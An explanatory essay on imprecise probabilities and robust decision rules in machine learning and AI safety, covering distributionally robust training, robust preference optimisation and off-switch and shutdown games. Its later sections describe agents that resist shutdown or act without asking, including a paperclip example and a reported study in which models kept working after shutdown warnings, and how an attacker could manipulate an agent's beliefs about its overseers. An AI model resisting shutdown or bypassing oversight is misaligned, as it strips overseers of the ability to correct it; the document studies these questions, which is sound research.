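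A language model's uncertainty about wording differs from its uncertainty about facts. It can be unsure whether to write "Paris" or "The capital is Paris" without doubting the answer, and it can give every token of a false sentence a high probability. A credal set meant to guide decisions therefore has to cover meanings, the level that *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses. A good test would ask factual questions in several wordings and check whether wide probability ranges predict wrong answers better than simple disagreement among the model's replies does.

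### Would a distribution over distributions do the same work?

A Bayesian neural network already produces a precise distribution over possible predictions, so critics can ask what a credal set adds. Suppose such a network gives equal weight to every probability of rust from 0 to 0.4. The average is 0.2, below the threshold of 1/4, so the farmer doesn't spray and expects to lose 40 × 0.2 = 8. If she could first learn the true probability, she would spray only when it was above 1/4, and her expected loss would fall to about 6.9. A laboratory test that revealed the true probability would therefore be worth up to about 1.1. This calculation depends on the distribution, and a range from 0 to 0.4 alone doesn't determine a single value for the test.

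The usual answer is that the evidence may not support the shape of that distribution. If 0.2 and 0.4 were the only candidates and equally likely, the average would be 0.3 and the farmer should spray. Both distributions fit inside the same range, and when data are scarce, the choice between them depends mostly on the designer's starting assumptions. Manchingal and colleagues similarly argue that Bayesian methods require such assumptions even where there is no relevant information. Also, for a single decision without a test, the farmer acts on the average alone, as if she knew the probability was 0.2.

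But credal methods need starting assumptions too. With half an imaginary record instead of two, the classifier that had seen three leaves would return only rust. Hofman and colleagues' method needs a cutoff for relative likelihood, and Manchingal and colleagues chose which groups of classes could receive mass. A designer can test how much these assumptions matter by repeating the decision with several reasonable starting distributions. If they all favour the same act, one distribution is enough. If they disagree, as they do about spraying, a credal set records that the choice is not settled by the data, and the system can pass the case to a person.

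## How do learning systems guard against a wrong model?

A credal classifier can send a doubtful leaf to a laboratory, but it learned from past leaves, and future ones may be different. Ordinary machine learning ignores this possibility. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad each error is, and training looks for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, replaces that average with a worst case:

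minimise over θ: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(θ)]

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions on which the model should perform well. A loss is a negative payoff, so this is Gamma-maximin with the parameters as the acts. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They also explain that a decision tuned to a single estimated distribution tends to exploit the estimate's errors, so it performs worse in practice than on the data.

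### Choosing the ambiguity set

Distributions with the same mean and variance can differ greatly, so Scarf's set includes some that plentiful data would rule out. Later researchers instead included every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the distribution of the training data.

One measure of distance is relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent's multiplier model also uses. The worst distribution within the radius then weights each training example in proportion to e^(loss/τ), and τ shrinks as the radius grows. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight examples, 0.5 on a ninth and 0.9 on a tenth, for an average of 0.22. With τ at 0.4, the weight of the worst example rises from 10% to 41%, and the weighted loss is 0.49. This guards against changes in how common the known kinds of case are. But *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*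 (2016) points out that such a set leaves out any distribution that gives any probability to something absent from the data. If a farmer's records contain only years with 500 or 600 mm of rain, no distribution in the set allows a year with 550 mm.

Another set of this family limits how much any example's weight can grow. If the limit is a factor of five, each of the ten examples can have at most half the weight. The worst case puts half on each of the two worst examples, for a loss of 0.7, which is the average over the worst fifth of the data. This tail average is called conditional value at risk, and *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives its standard formula:

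CVaR_α = min over t of { t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

In the example α is 0.8, and t = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.7.

Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. A radius of 10 mm allows every rainfall record to shift by 10 mm, or a tenth of them to shift by 100 mm, so the set includes years unlike any in the records. Suppose the records average 600 mm and the crops respond to rain as in the info-gap example. With a radius of ρ mm, the lower expectations are 60 − 0.2ρ for wheat and 55 − 0.025ρ for millet. Wheat is better up to a radius of about 29 mm, and millet beyond it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes how a radius of zero reduces the rule to the plain average over the data, while a large enough radius turns it into maximin.

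### Groups within the data

Sometimes the designer knows which part of the data may be misleading and can divide it into groups. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and two models have these losses:

| Model | Loss on the 95% group | Loss on the 5% group | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0775 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.25 |

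Ordinary training selects A. Group DRO, whose ambiguity set contains every possible mixture of the groups, selects B. A mixture's average loss never exceeds the loss of its worst group, so the worst mixture contains only that group. B is worth considering if the small group might grow at all, but it has a lower average loss than A only when that group makes up more than 22% of cases.

A group's share of the training data can be accidental. In the medical setting of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. Its share depends on which tests doctors ordered when the data were collected, and this may change as clinical practice does.

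Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran an early and influential test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore do well on average by relying on the background. Similarly, hair colour is correlated with gender in CelebA, and contradictory sentences are correlated with words such as "never" in MultiNLI.

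| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues obtained the group DRO figures by stopping training early. With standard settings, group DRO gave no improvement on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A large network can fit every training example, which brings its loss near zero on every group, so minimising the worst group's loss has the same effect as minimising the average. Stopping early prevents a perfect fit, so training has to trade one group's errors against another's.

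*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group distributionally robust optimization (DRO) improved most models by a fairly steady margin, but that methods which first identify the misleading feature improved them more. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the minority cases that the model had misclassified, but lowered accuracy on the majority. In the experiments of *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered two measures of the quality of the model's labels by 2.1 and 1.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A gentler version of the reweighting raised both by 1.1 points. A lower worst-case loss in training therefore doesn't guarantee better output. Group DRO also needs someone to label the groups in advance, so it offers little protection against a problem that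 nobody has noticed.

### Training language models on preferences

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses, one of which a rater preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, relative to a reference copy of the model. The raters may differ from the people who later use the model.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two robust versions of DPO, one using a Wasserstein set and the other a relative-entropy set. In one test they trained small models on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. Plain DPO deteriorated as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the relative-entropy version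 raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.62 to as much as 0.75. On MuSR, a reasoning test, the same setting lowered the model's score from 0.44 to 0.36.

Later work makes the IFEval gain look smaller. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model with plain DPO on different data and got an IFEval score of 0.754, about the same as the best robust result of Xu and colleagues. They also compared seven methods under several kinds of shift. The Wasserstein version beat plain DPO on a small Qwen model but lost to it on a small Llama model. Their own method, which allows for changes in the mix of groups, the wording of prompts and the preferences, had the best average accuracy on both small models. In both papers the preferences came from reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, so the results are indirect evidence about real users.

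Jian and Yang also show how robustness limits what a model learns. The margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response, and is zero when the relative odds of the two responses are the same as in the reference model. Suppose a fraction ρ of the preferences might be reversed in use. The margin with the lowest worst-case loss is

log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

for ρ between 0 and 1/2. It is 4.6 if 1% might be reversed and 1.4 if 20% might be. At 50% or more it is zero, and the best response to the data is to learn nothing from it. If ρ is zero, as in plain DPO, the margin has no upper limit, so the model can become extremely confident on the basis of one rater's choice.

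### Planning step by step

A classifier makes one prediction at a time, but a robot or a trading program makes a sequence of choices, each of which affects the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some situation s (the field calls it a state), chooses an act a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new situation s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that these probabilities belong to an ambiguity set 𝒰(s, a). The value V of each situation then satisfies a worst-case form of the Bellman equation, which is the basic equation of planning:

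V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒰(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next step's value.

Suppose a pump earns 10 a year if it runs hard, 7 if it runs gently, and nothing once it breaks. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The best estimates of the pump's chance of surviving a year are 0.9 if it runs hard and 0.95 if it runs gently. Running it hard every year is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 52.6, and running it gently is worth 48.3. If the chances could be as low as 0.6 when it runs hard and 0.9 when it runs gently, the worst-case values are 21.7 and 36.8, so the robust plan is to run it gently.

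Researchers usually give each situation and act its own ambiguity set, as *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) does in its robust MDPs. This is a form of the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider required of credal sets. The imaginary opponent's choice for one pair of situation and act doesn't restrict its choice for any other, so the planner can solve the equation one situation at a time. If the sets are linked, the worst case in each situation depends on the whole plan, so the equation no longer holds and finding the best plan can be computationally intractable.

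But separate sets can include combinations that could never happen. Suppose a drive has two legs, each of which takes one hour in light traffic and three in heavy traffic, and a football match will cause heavy traffic on exactly one of them. The drive will take four hours. A planner with a separate set for each leg has to allow for heavy traffic on both, a total of six hours, and would take a five-hour train instead.

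### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, a system has to learn from old records, such as a hospital's past treatments, without trying anything itself. If it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will often pick one whose estimate is too high because the records contain few cases of it.

Learning systems usually guard against a wrong model with pessimism, which means subtracting a larger penalty from estimates based on fewer data. Suppose an old drug cured 248 of 400 patients, or 62%, and a new drug cured 3 of 4, or 75%. With a penalty of 1/√n for n patients, the old drug scores 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57 and the new one 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A pessimistic learner therefore recommends the old drug.

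Pessimism limits how much worse the learner's choice can be than any alternative, provided that every true value is within its penalty of the estimate. The chosen act's true value is at least its score, which is the estimate minus the penalty, and no other act has a higher score. Any other act's score is at most two penalties below its true value, so the learner's choice is worse than that act by at most twice that act's penalty. For a sequence of acts, the penalties add up along the path that the alternative plan would take, so the data need to cover only one good plan, not every possible plan. If the best act is rare in the records, as the new drug may be, the guarantee is almost worthless.

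Language models trained to score well on a reward model have a similar problem, called overoptimisation. Training finds responses that the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score. If three reward models give one answer 6, 6 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1, the second has the higher average, but this method picks the first because its lowest score is higher. Xu and colleagues mention a related 2024 method that uses disagreement within an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and reduce overoptimisation. An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. If the raters preferred long answers whatever their quality, every reward model trained on their ratings will probably score long answers too highly.

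### Agents that reason about whole worlds

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a theoretical agent that applies pessimism to complete models of the world. It updates a probability for each model in the standard way and selects the most probable models until their total probability passes a threshold β. It chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A new act gives a reward of 10 under the first two and −100 under the third, while a familiar act gives 5 under all three. The new act has the higher expected reward, 7.8. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new act. If β is 0.99, it also considers the third and chooses the familiar act.

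Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the available models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Because such an agent would explore too little, it sometimes hands over control to a mentor, such as a human. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. The agent is idealised, and it is unclear whether its caution would make a real system safer overall.

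Both the guarantee and ordinary Bayesian learning require the agent's models to include the true world or something close to it. This is hard to achieve if the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. A Bayesian agent whose models are all wrong can still become very confident in one of them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, replaces each complete model with a partial one, a set of distributions that leaves parts of the world unspecified. The agent judges a plan by its lower expectation.

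The theory also changes how an agent learns. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that after an observation, the agent records the value each distribution gave to the possibilities that were ruled out. This avoids the reversal in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, where the chooser planned to pick blue but switched to red on learning that the ball was not yellow. Yellow would have paid 10, so for a distribution that gives yellow a probability y, the agent carries forward 10y. Picking red is then worth 10/3 + 10y, which is 3.33 at its lowest, and picking blue is worth 10 × (2/3 − y) + 10y = 6.67 for every y, so the agent sticks to blue. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection still applies, because the choice depends on a payoff that can no longer occur.

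Aryal and colleagues built a first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. They report that it had better worst-case performance than a Bayesian agent when some probabilities were unknown. This is expected of an agent designed to maximise its worst-case performance, so the result mainly shows that the method can run on a computer.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies credal sets to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. Some of those programs stop making predictions partway through, so the agent's probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, whereas it is commonly interpreted as the agent's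 chance of dying. The agent's beliefs are then a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability, and choosing the plan with the highest Choquet value amounts to Gamma-maximin.

When rewards are never negative and can be zero, interpreting the missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same values, because the worst possible future gives no reward, as death does. Otherwise the values can differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe act gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a risky act gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction each time. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and always choosing the safe act is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky act is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possible future still gives 1 per step, which raises the value of the risky act to 4/3.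 The Gamma-maximin agent therefore takes more risk here. Wyeth and Hutter add that their interpretation doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that one could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

### Exploration and the size of the set

An agent that always assumes the worst may never find out that it is wrong. Suppose one act always yields 0.5, and another always yields the same unknown amount between 0 and 1. Under Gamma-maximin, the agent chooses the 0.5 forever. Trying the unknown act once would lose at most 0.5, and if that act yields 0.9, the agent would gain an extra 0.4 in every later round.

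Kosoy's robust bandits, introduced in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), address this problem. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among acts with unknown payoffs. Here each hypothesis gives every act a credal set, and an opponent picks the actual distribution from the true hypothesis's set in each round. The learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the opponent does within it. In the example, it would treat each possible payoff as a separate hypothesis and try the unknown act. Its shortfall is measured against the payoff that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak prove that, for one class of problems, an efficient program can keep the total shortfall growing only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred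 times as many rounds means only about ten times the shortfall. They also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so this approach may not scale to realistic environments.

Robust training can also need more data. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of their Wasserstein version of DPO that shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of examples, while the bound for plain DPO shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference.

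The remaining difficulty is how large to make the ambiguity set. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) found that performance on the worst group stopped improving at modest levels of robustness, while overall error stayed fairly stable over a wide range, so the choice may not need to be exact. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) analyses the common method of picking the setting with the lowest worst-group loss on data held back from training. This works when future cases come from the groups in the held-back data. A hospital about to serve a new kind of patient has no such data, so the system's designers have to judge how different those patients might be.

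## Should AI agents hold precise or imprecise probabilities?

Designers can make an AI agent cautious by giving it an ambiguity set, or by penalising estimates that rest on few data, as pessimistic reinforcement learning does. Some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable agent would lose this caution and act on precise probabilities whatever its designers intended, because any other way of choosing wastes value. If they are right, it hardly matters whether imprecise probabilities would make the agent safer.

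### The argument from exploitation

The argument goes back to work by Steve Omohundro in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it further. It has three steps:

1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Developers train and select systems for competence, and an agent that can lose value in this way is less competent. Highly capable agents will therefore not be exploitable.
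3. So highly capable agents will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximise expected utility.

The usual axioms are completeness (the agent can rank any two options), transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough. This version takes the agent's probabilities as given. Showing that the probabilities are also precise requires a theorem like Savage's, which assumes completeness too.

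Agents with credal sets can violate different axioms. Bewley's unanimity rule leaves options unranked, so it violates completeness. Gamma-maximin ranks everything but violates independence.

### A money pump for unranked options

Completeness is the most disputed of the axioms. Violating it can cost an agent money, as with the farmer's contracts. Under the unanimity rule, the farmer had no preference between A and C, or between C and E, so she might swap A for C and then C for E, which always pays 1 less than A. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and it can work even on an agent that knows from the start which offers are coming.

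The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave the most extensive version of the money-pump argument in 2022. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), his arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so those axioms lose support if his money pump for completeness fails.

The pump never forces the agent to lose, because the agent could have refused either trade without acting against a preference. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, such as never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that had given up A for C would then refuse E.

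This policy doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, provided that it foresees the offers and its preferences are transitive. Suppose it turns down X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. It would not have moved on if it preferred X to both, so it does not prefer X to at least one of them, say Z. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. In that case the agent does not also prefer Y to Z, because by transitivity it would then prefer X to Z.

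Gustafsson answers that a rational agent's preferences should not depend on what it turned down in the past. Elga raised the same objection against people who stick to plans. Thornley thinks this is beside the point for AI, since designers need only know whether they can train an agent to keep to a plan. Thornley's reply seems right for agents designed to have incomplete preferences. It is weaker as a prediction about other agents, because we don't know whether ordinary training would lead them to keep to a plan.

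The policy also makes the agent's preferences look more complete over time. Each refusal rules out some later options, so after many trades the agent may choose much as if it had ranked everything. This may be why the philosopher Adam Bales suspects, without developing the point, that the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences succeeds if the aim is only to predict an agent's behaviour.

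### The complete class theorem

People also cite the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald, in support of the argument. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under the theorem's conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some distribution that gives every state a probability above zero.

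The theorem requires a list of states, a utility for each outcome, and usually the ability to randomise. Because it assumes that the agent can already rank the outcomes, it cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences. It does not apply to an agent whose values don't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album.

An agent with definite utilities and a credal set can make a series of bets that is certain to win less than another series it could have made. Elga's two bets, A and B, together pay 5 however the coin lands. Suppose someone offers the agent both on Monday and both again on Tuesday, on the same toss. If it takes only A on Monday and only B on Tuesday, it wins 5 for certain, but taking all four bets would have won it 10. Each day's choice is reasonable for some probability of heads, but no single probability supports both.

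An agent that avoids such losses will therefore bet on any one question as if it had a single probability. The theorem doesn't determine which probability to use. It also doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs, so an agent could keep a wide credal set and still bet consistently by remembering its earlier choices.

### How strong is the pressure?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that every part of the exploitation argument fails as it stands. One problem is that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return.

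Bales also doubts that training would remove every exploitable habit. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's own ranking is consistent. Companies face strong competition and still use majority voting, so either the weakness does them little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh it. To exploit an agent through its preferences, someone must also know those preferences and be able to offer the right trades. Such a person could often cheat the agent more easily by lying, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against that.

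Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. Exact expected utility maximisation takes an impractical amount of computation when an agent distinguishes many states, a problem that *Math for AI safety* (2026) also calls serious. Instead of working to make its preferences consistent, the agent could, say, try to understand the stock market better.

Even if the argument worked, it would let us predict very little, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It may value a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case nobody has exploited it. To predict anything, we need to know something about the agent's utilities.

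Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that training pushes agents closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in common situations and those where others are likely to exploit them. Evidence from language models fits this conclusion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has models choose between portfolios without reasoning first, and infers their preferences from the scores they give to each answer before choosing. The models were coherent about the economic content, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or their order changed.

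Training can also make an agent act on precise probabilities, even when no one could exploit it for being imprecise. Reinforcement learning gives an agent a single-number reward and usually maximises the average over training episodes. If human overseers were reliable in 90% of those episodes, the agent learns to act as if the probability of a reliable overseer were 0.9. But developers control much of this pressure towards precision because they choose the objective. Optimising for the worst group of cases instead of the average would produce a different agent.

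### An off-switch game

Since developers can choose which kind of agent to build, it matters which is safer. A common test case is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot wants to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human approve or reject it. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot thinks that a hotel booking is equally likely to have any value to its user between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, the user will approve the booking 60% of the time. Approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

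The following version is an illustration with invented numbers. A plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The overseer errs with probability e, which means approving a bad plan or rejecting a good one. If the agent defers, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

| | Act unasked | Defer | Switch off |
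|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10(2p − 1) | 10(p − e) | 0 |
| p from 0.3 to 0.7, e = 0 | −4 to 4 | 3 to 7 | 0 |
| p from 0.3 to 0.7, e from 0 to 0.5 | −4 to 4 | −2 to 7 | 0 |

If the overseer never makes mistakes, deferring beats either alternative by at least 3 at every p in the range. Maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin therefore all require the agent to defer, and so does expected utility for any precise p in the range.

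The rules disagree when e could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Under Gamma-maximin the agent switches itself off, because its worst-case expected value is then 0, compared with −2 for deferring and −4 for acting unasked. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit all three options. They permit acting unasked because at p = 0.7 and e = 0.5 acting is worth 4 and deferring only 2. Minimax regret, applied to the expected values, still selects deferring, which is never more than 2 worse than the best option, while each alternative can be 7 worse. A precise agent that takes the middle of each range, p = 0.5 and e = 0.25, also defers.

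So the same credal set can lead an agent to shut down, ask or act without permission, depending on the decision rule. The rules agree if the overseers' error rate is certainly below 0.3, because deferring is then the best option at every p in the range. For a developer who wants an agent that asks, measuring how often overseers make mistakes would be more useful here than choosing between precise and imprecise credences.

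### Agents that would rather not ask

The robot in the original off-switch game defers because asking gives it information, and by Good's theorem free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that agents with imprecise credences or ambiguity aversion may not value learning, as in White's coin example, so they are not guaranteed to defer.

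In the illustration, suppose the agent can hear the overseer's answer and then decide for itself. After a "yes", the probability that the plan is good is

p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e)

After a "yes", this probability could still be as low as 0.3, at p = 0.3 and e = 0.5, so the lower expectation of acting is still −4. A Gamma-maximin agent therefore switches off whether the overseer says "yes" or "no", and the answer is of no use to it.

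It can be rational even for a precise agent to refuse free information. Good's theorem rules this out only for agents that are certain they will update their probabilities correctly. Neth thinks that an advanced agent would assign some probability to updating wrongly, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable.

A precise agent may also ignore what it hears. In another of Neth's examples, the robot thinks the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking the user and following the answer has an expected value of 40.5 if the answer is always accurate, but less than 40 if it is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, the robot would lose nothing by listening, but it would book even if the user refused.

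That could be sensible if the robot's probabilities are good. But the off-switch game was attractive because human preferences are hard to specify exactly, and Neth argues that a good prior over them is presumably just as hard to specify. He adds that even rare failures to defer may be too many when an act is irreversible.

An AI that knows things the human doesn't can also do best by avoiding shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the agent helps a perfectly rational human, and that allowing limited communication between the two can make the agent defer less. These agents have precise probabilities, so precision does not guarantee deference either.

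### Uncertainty about what people want

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns a human's utilities from her past choices. She sometimes errs because she finds similar options hard to tell apart. If a new plan is better than the status quo by d, she approves it with probability Φ(d/σ), where σ measures how hard she finds the comparison and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

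Suppose σ is 1. If the robot is sure that d = 1, she will approve 84% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.84 and acting is worth 1. If it is sure that d = −1, deferring is worth −0.16 and doing nothing is worth 0. A robot that is certain about her utility therefore never gains by deferring. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, deferring is worth 0.34, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.

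Benavoli and colleagues prove that such uncertainty is necessary, but not sufficient, for the robot to defer to a human who makes mistakes. If the robot is 95% sure that d = 1, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring about 0.79, so it acts. A precise probability of 1/2 is uncertain enough to make the robot defer, so the result supports making agents unsure of what people want, but not giving them imprecise credences in particular.

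Imprecision also arises when the human can't rank the options. A rater whose preferences help to train a language model must pick one of two answers, and if she finds them incomparable, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that she will then appear irrational to the robot. In the illustration, the robot would overestimate e and have less reason to ask her.

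One proposal is to learn from choices in which the human may select several options instead of one. The human then has several utility functions, for instance one for an answer's accuracy and one for its kindness. Maximality and E-admissibility work much as they do with credal sets, with utility functions in place of probability distributions. This requires an interface that lets raters say they can't choose instead of making them pick one answer.

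### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't interfere with the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult. Roughly, agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether it is pressed, and more patient agents will give up more to get the outcome they prefer.

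The second result assumes completeness, so Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. Such an agent has preferences only between "trajectories" (possible courses of its life) of the same length, so it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either is. Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind will compare two acts separately for each possible length, and will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

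Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is more likely to run longer.

| | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting would, whether the agent's life is short or long. The agent still assigns a precise probability to every length of life, so its incomplete preferences come from its values, not its beliefs.

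The main advantage of Thornley's method is that it doesn't rely on giving the agent good goals. Designers train the agent by giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. The guarantee covers only cases in which resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to be nearly neutral about game length and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that the approach sacrifices too much. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, but an agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time, however many coins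 the extra steps would bring.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models kept working on maths problems after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people may comply without any special preferences. This is reasonable for agents with good goals, but Thornley's method is meant as a safeguard in case an agent's goals turn out to be bad.

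Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other goal. Like the agent in Bales's example, such an agent violates continuity, and it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion. The designers would probably have to choose a cutoff below which the agent ignores probabilities.

### Weighing the risks

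Imprecise probabilities can make an agent too passive. In the illustration, a Gamma-maximin agent that doubts its overseer switches itself off even though the plan could be worth 10 and the overseer might never err. A developer might accept this passivity in an agent that books hotels, but not in one that runs a hospital's power supply.

An agent that reasons from the worst case may also not be passive, because its choice depends on what happens by default. Suppose switching off is worth −5 instead of 0, perhaps because patients depend on the machine, and the same loss occurs if the overseer rejects the plan. With p from 0.3 to 0.7 and e from 0 to 0.5, the lower expectations are −4 for acting, −4.5 for deferring and −5 for switching off. The agent now acts without asking, although its beliefs and decision rule are the same as before.

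Whoever draws the credal set also has a great deal of control over what the agent does. If the designers narrow the range of p to between 0.6 and 0.7 and leave switching off worth 0, acting has a lower expectation of 2 and deferring has one of 1, so the agent acts without asking. With the original range for p, the agent defers if the upper limit on the overseer's error rate is 0.29 and switches off if it is 0.31. An attacker could exploit this sensitivity by planting evidence that the overseers are unreliable. The problem is easier to overlook in a system that its makers describe as cautious. Some language models already avoid unknown odds almost every time, although it is not clear that anyone intended this.

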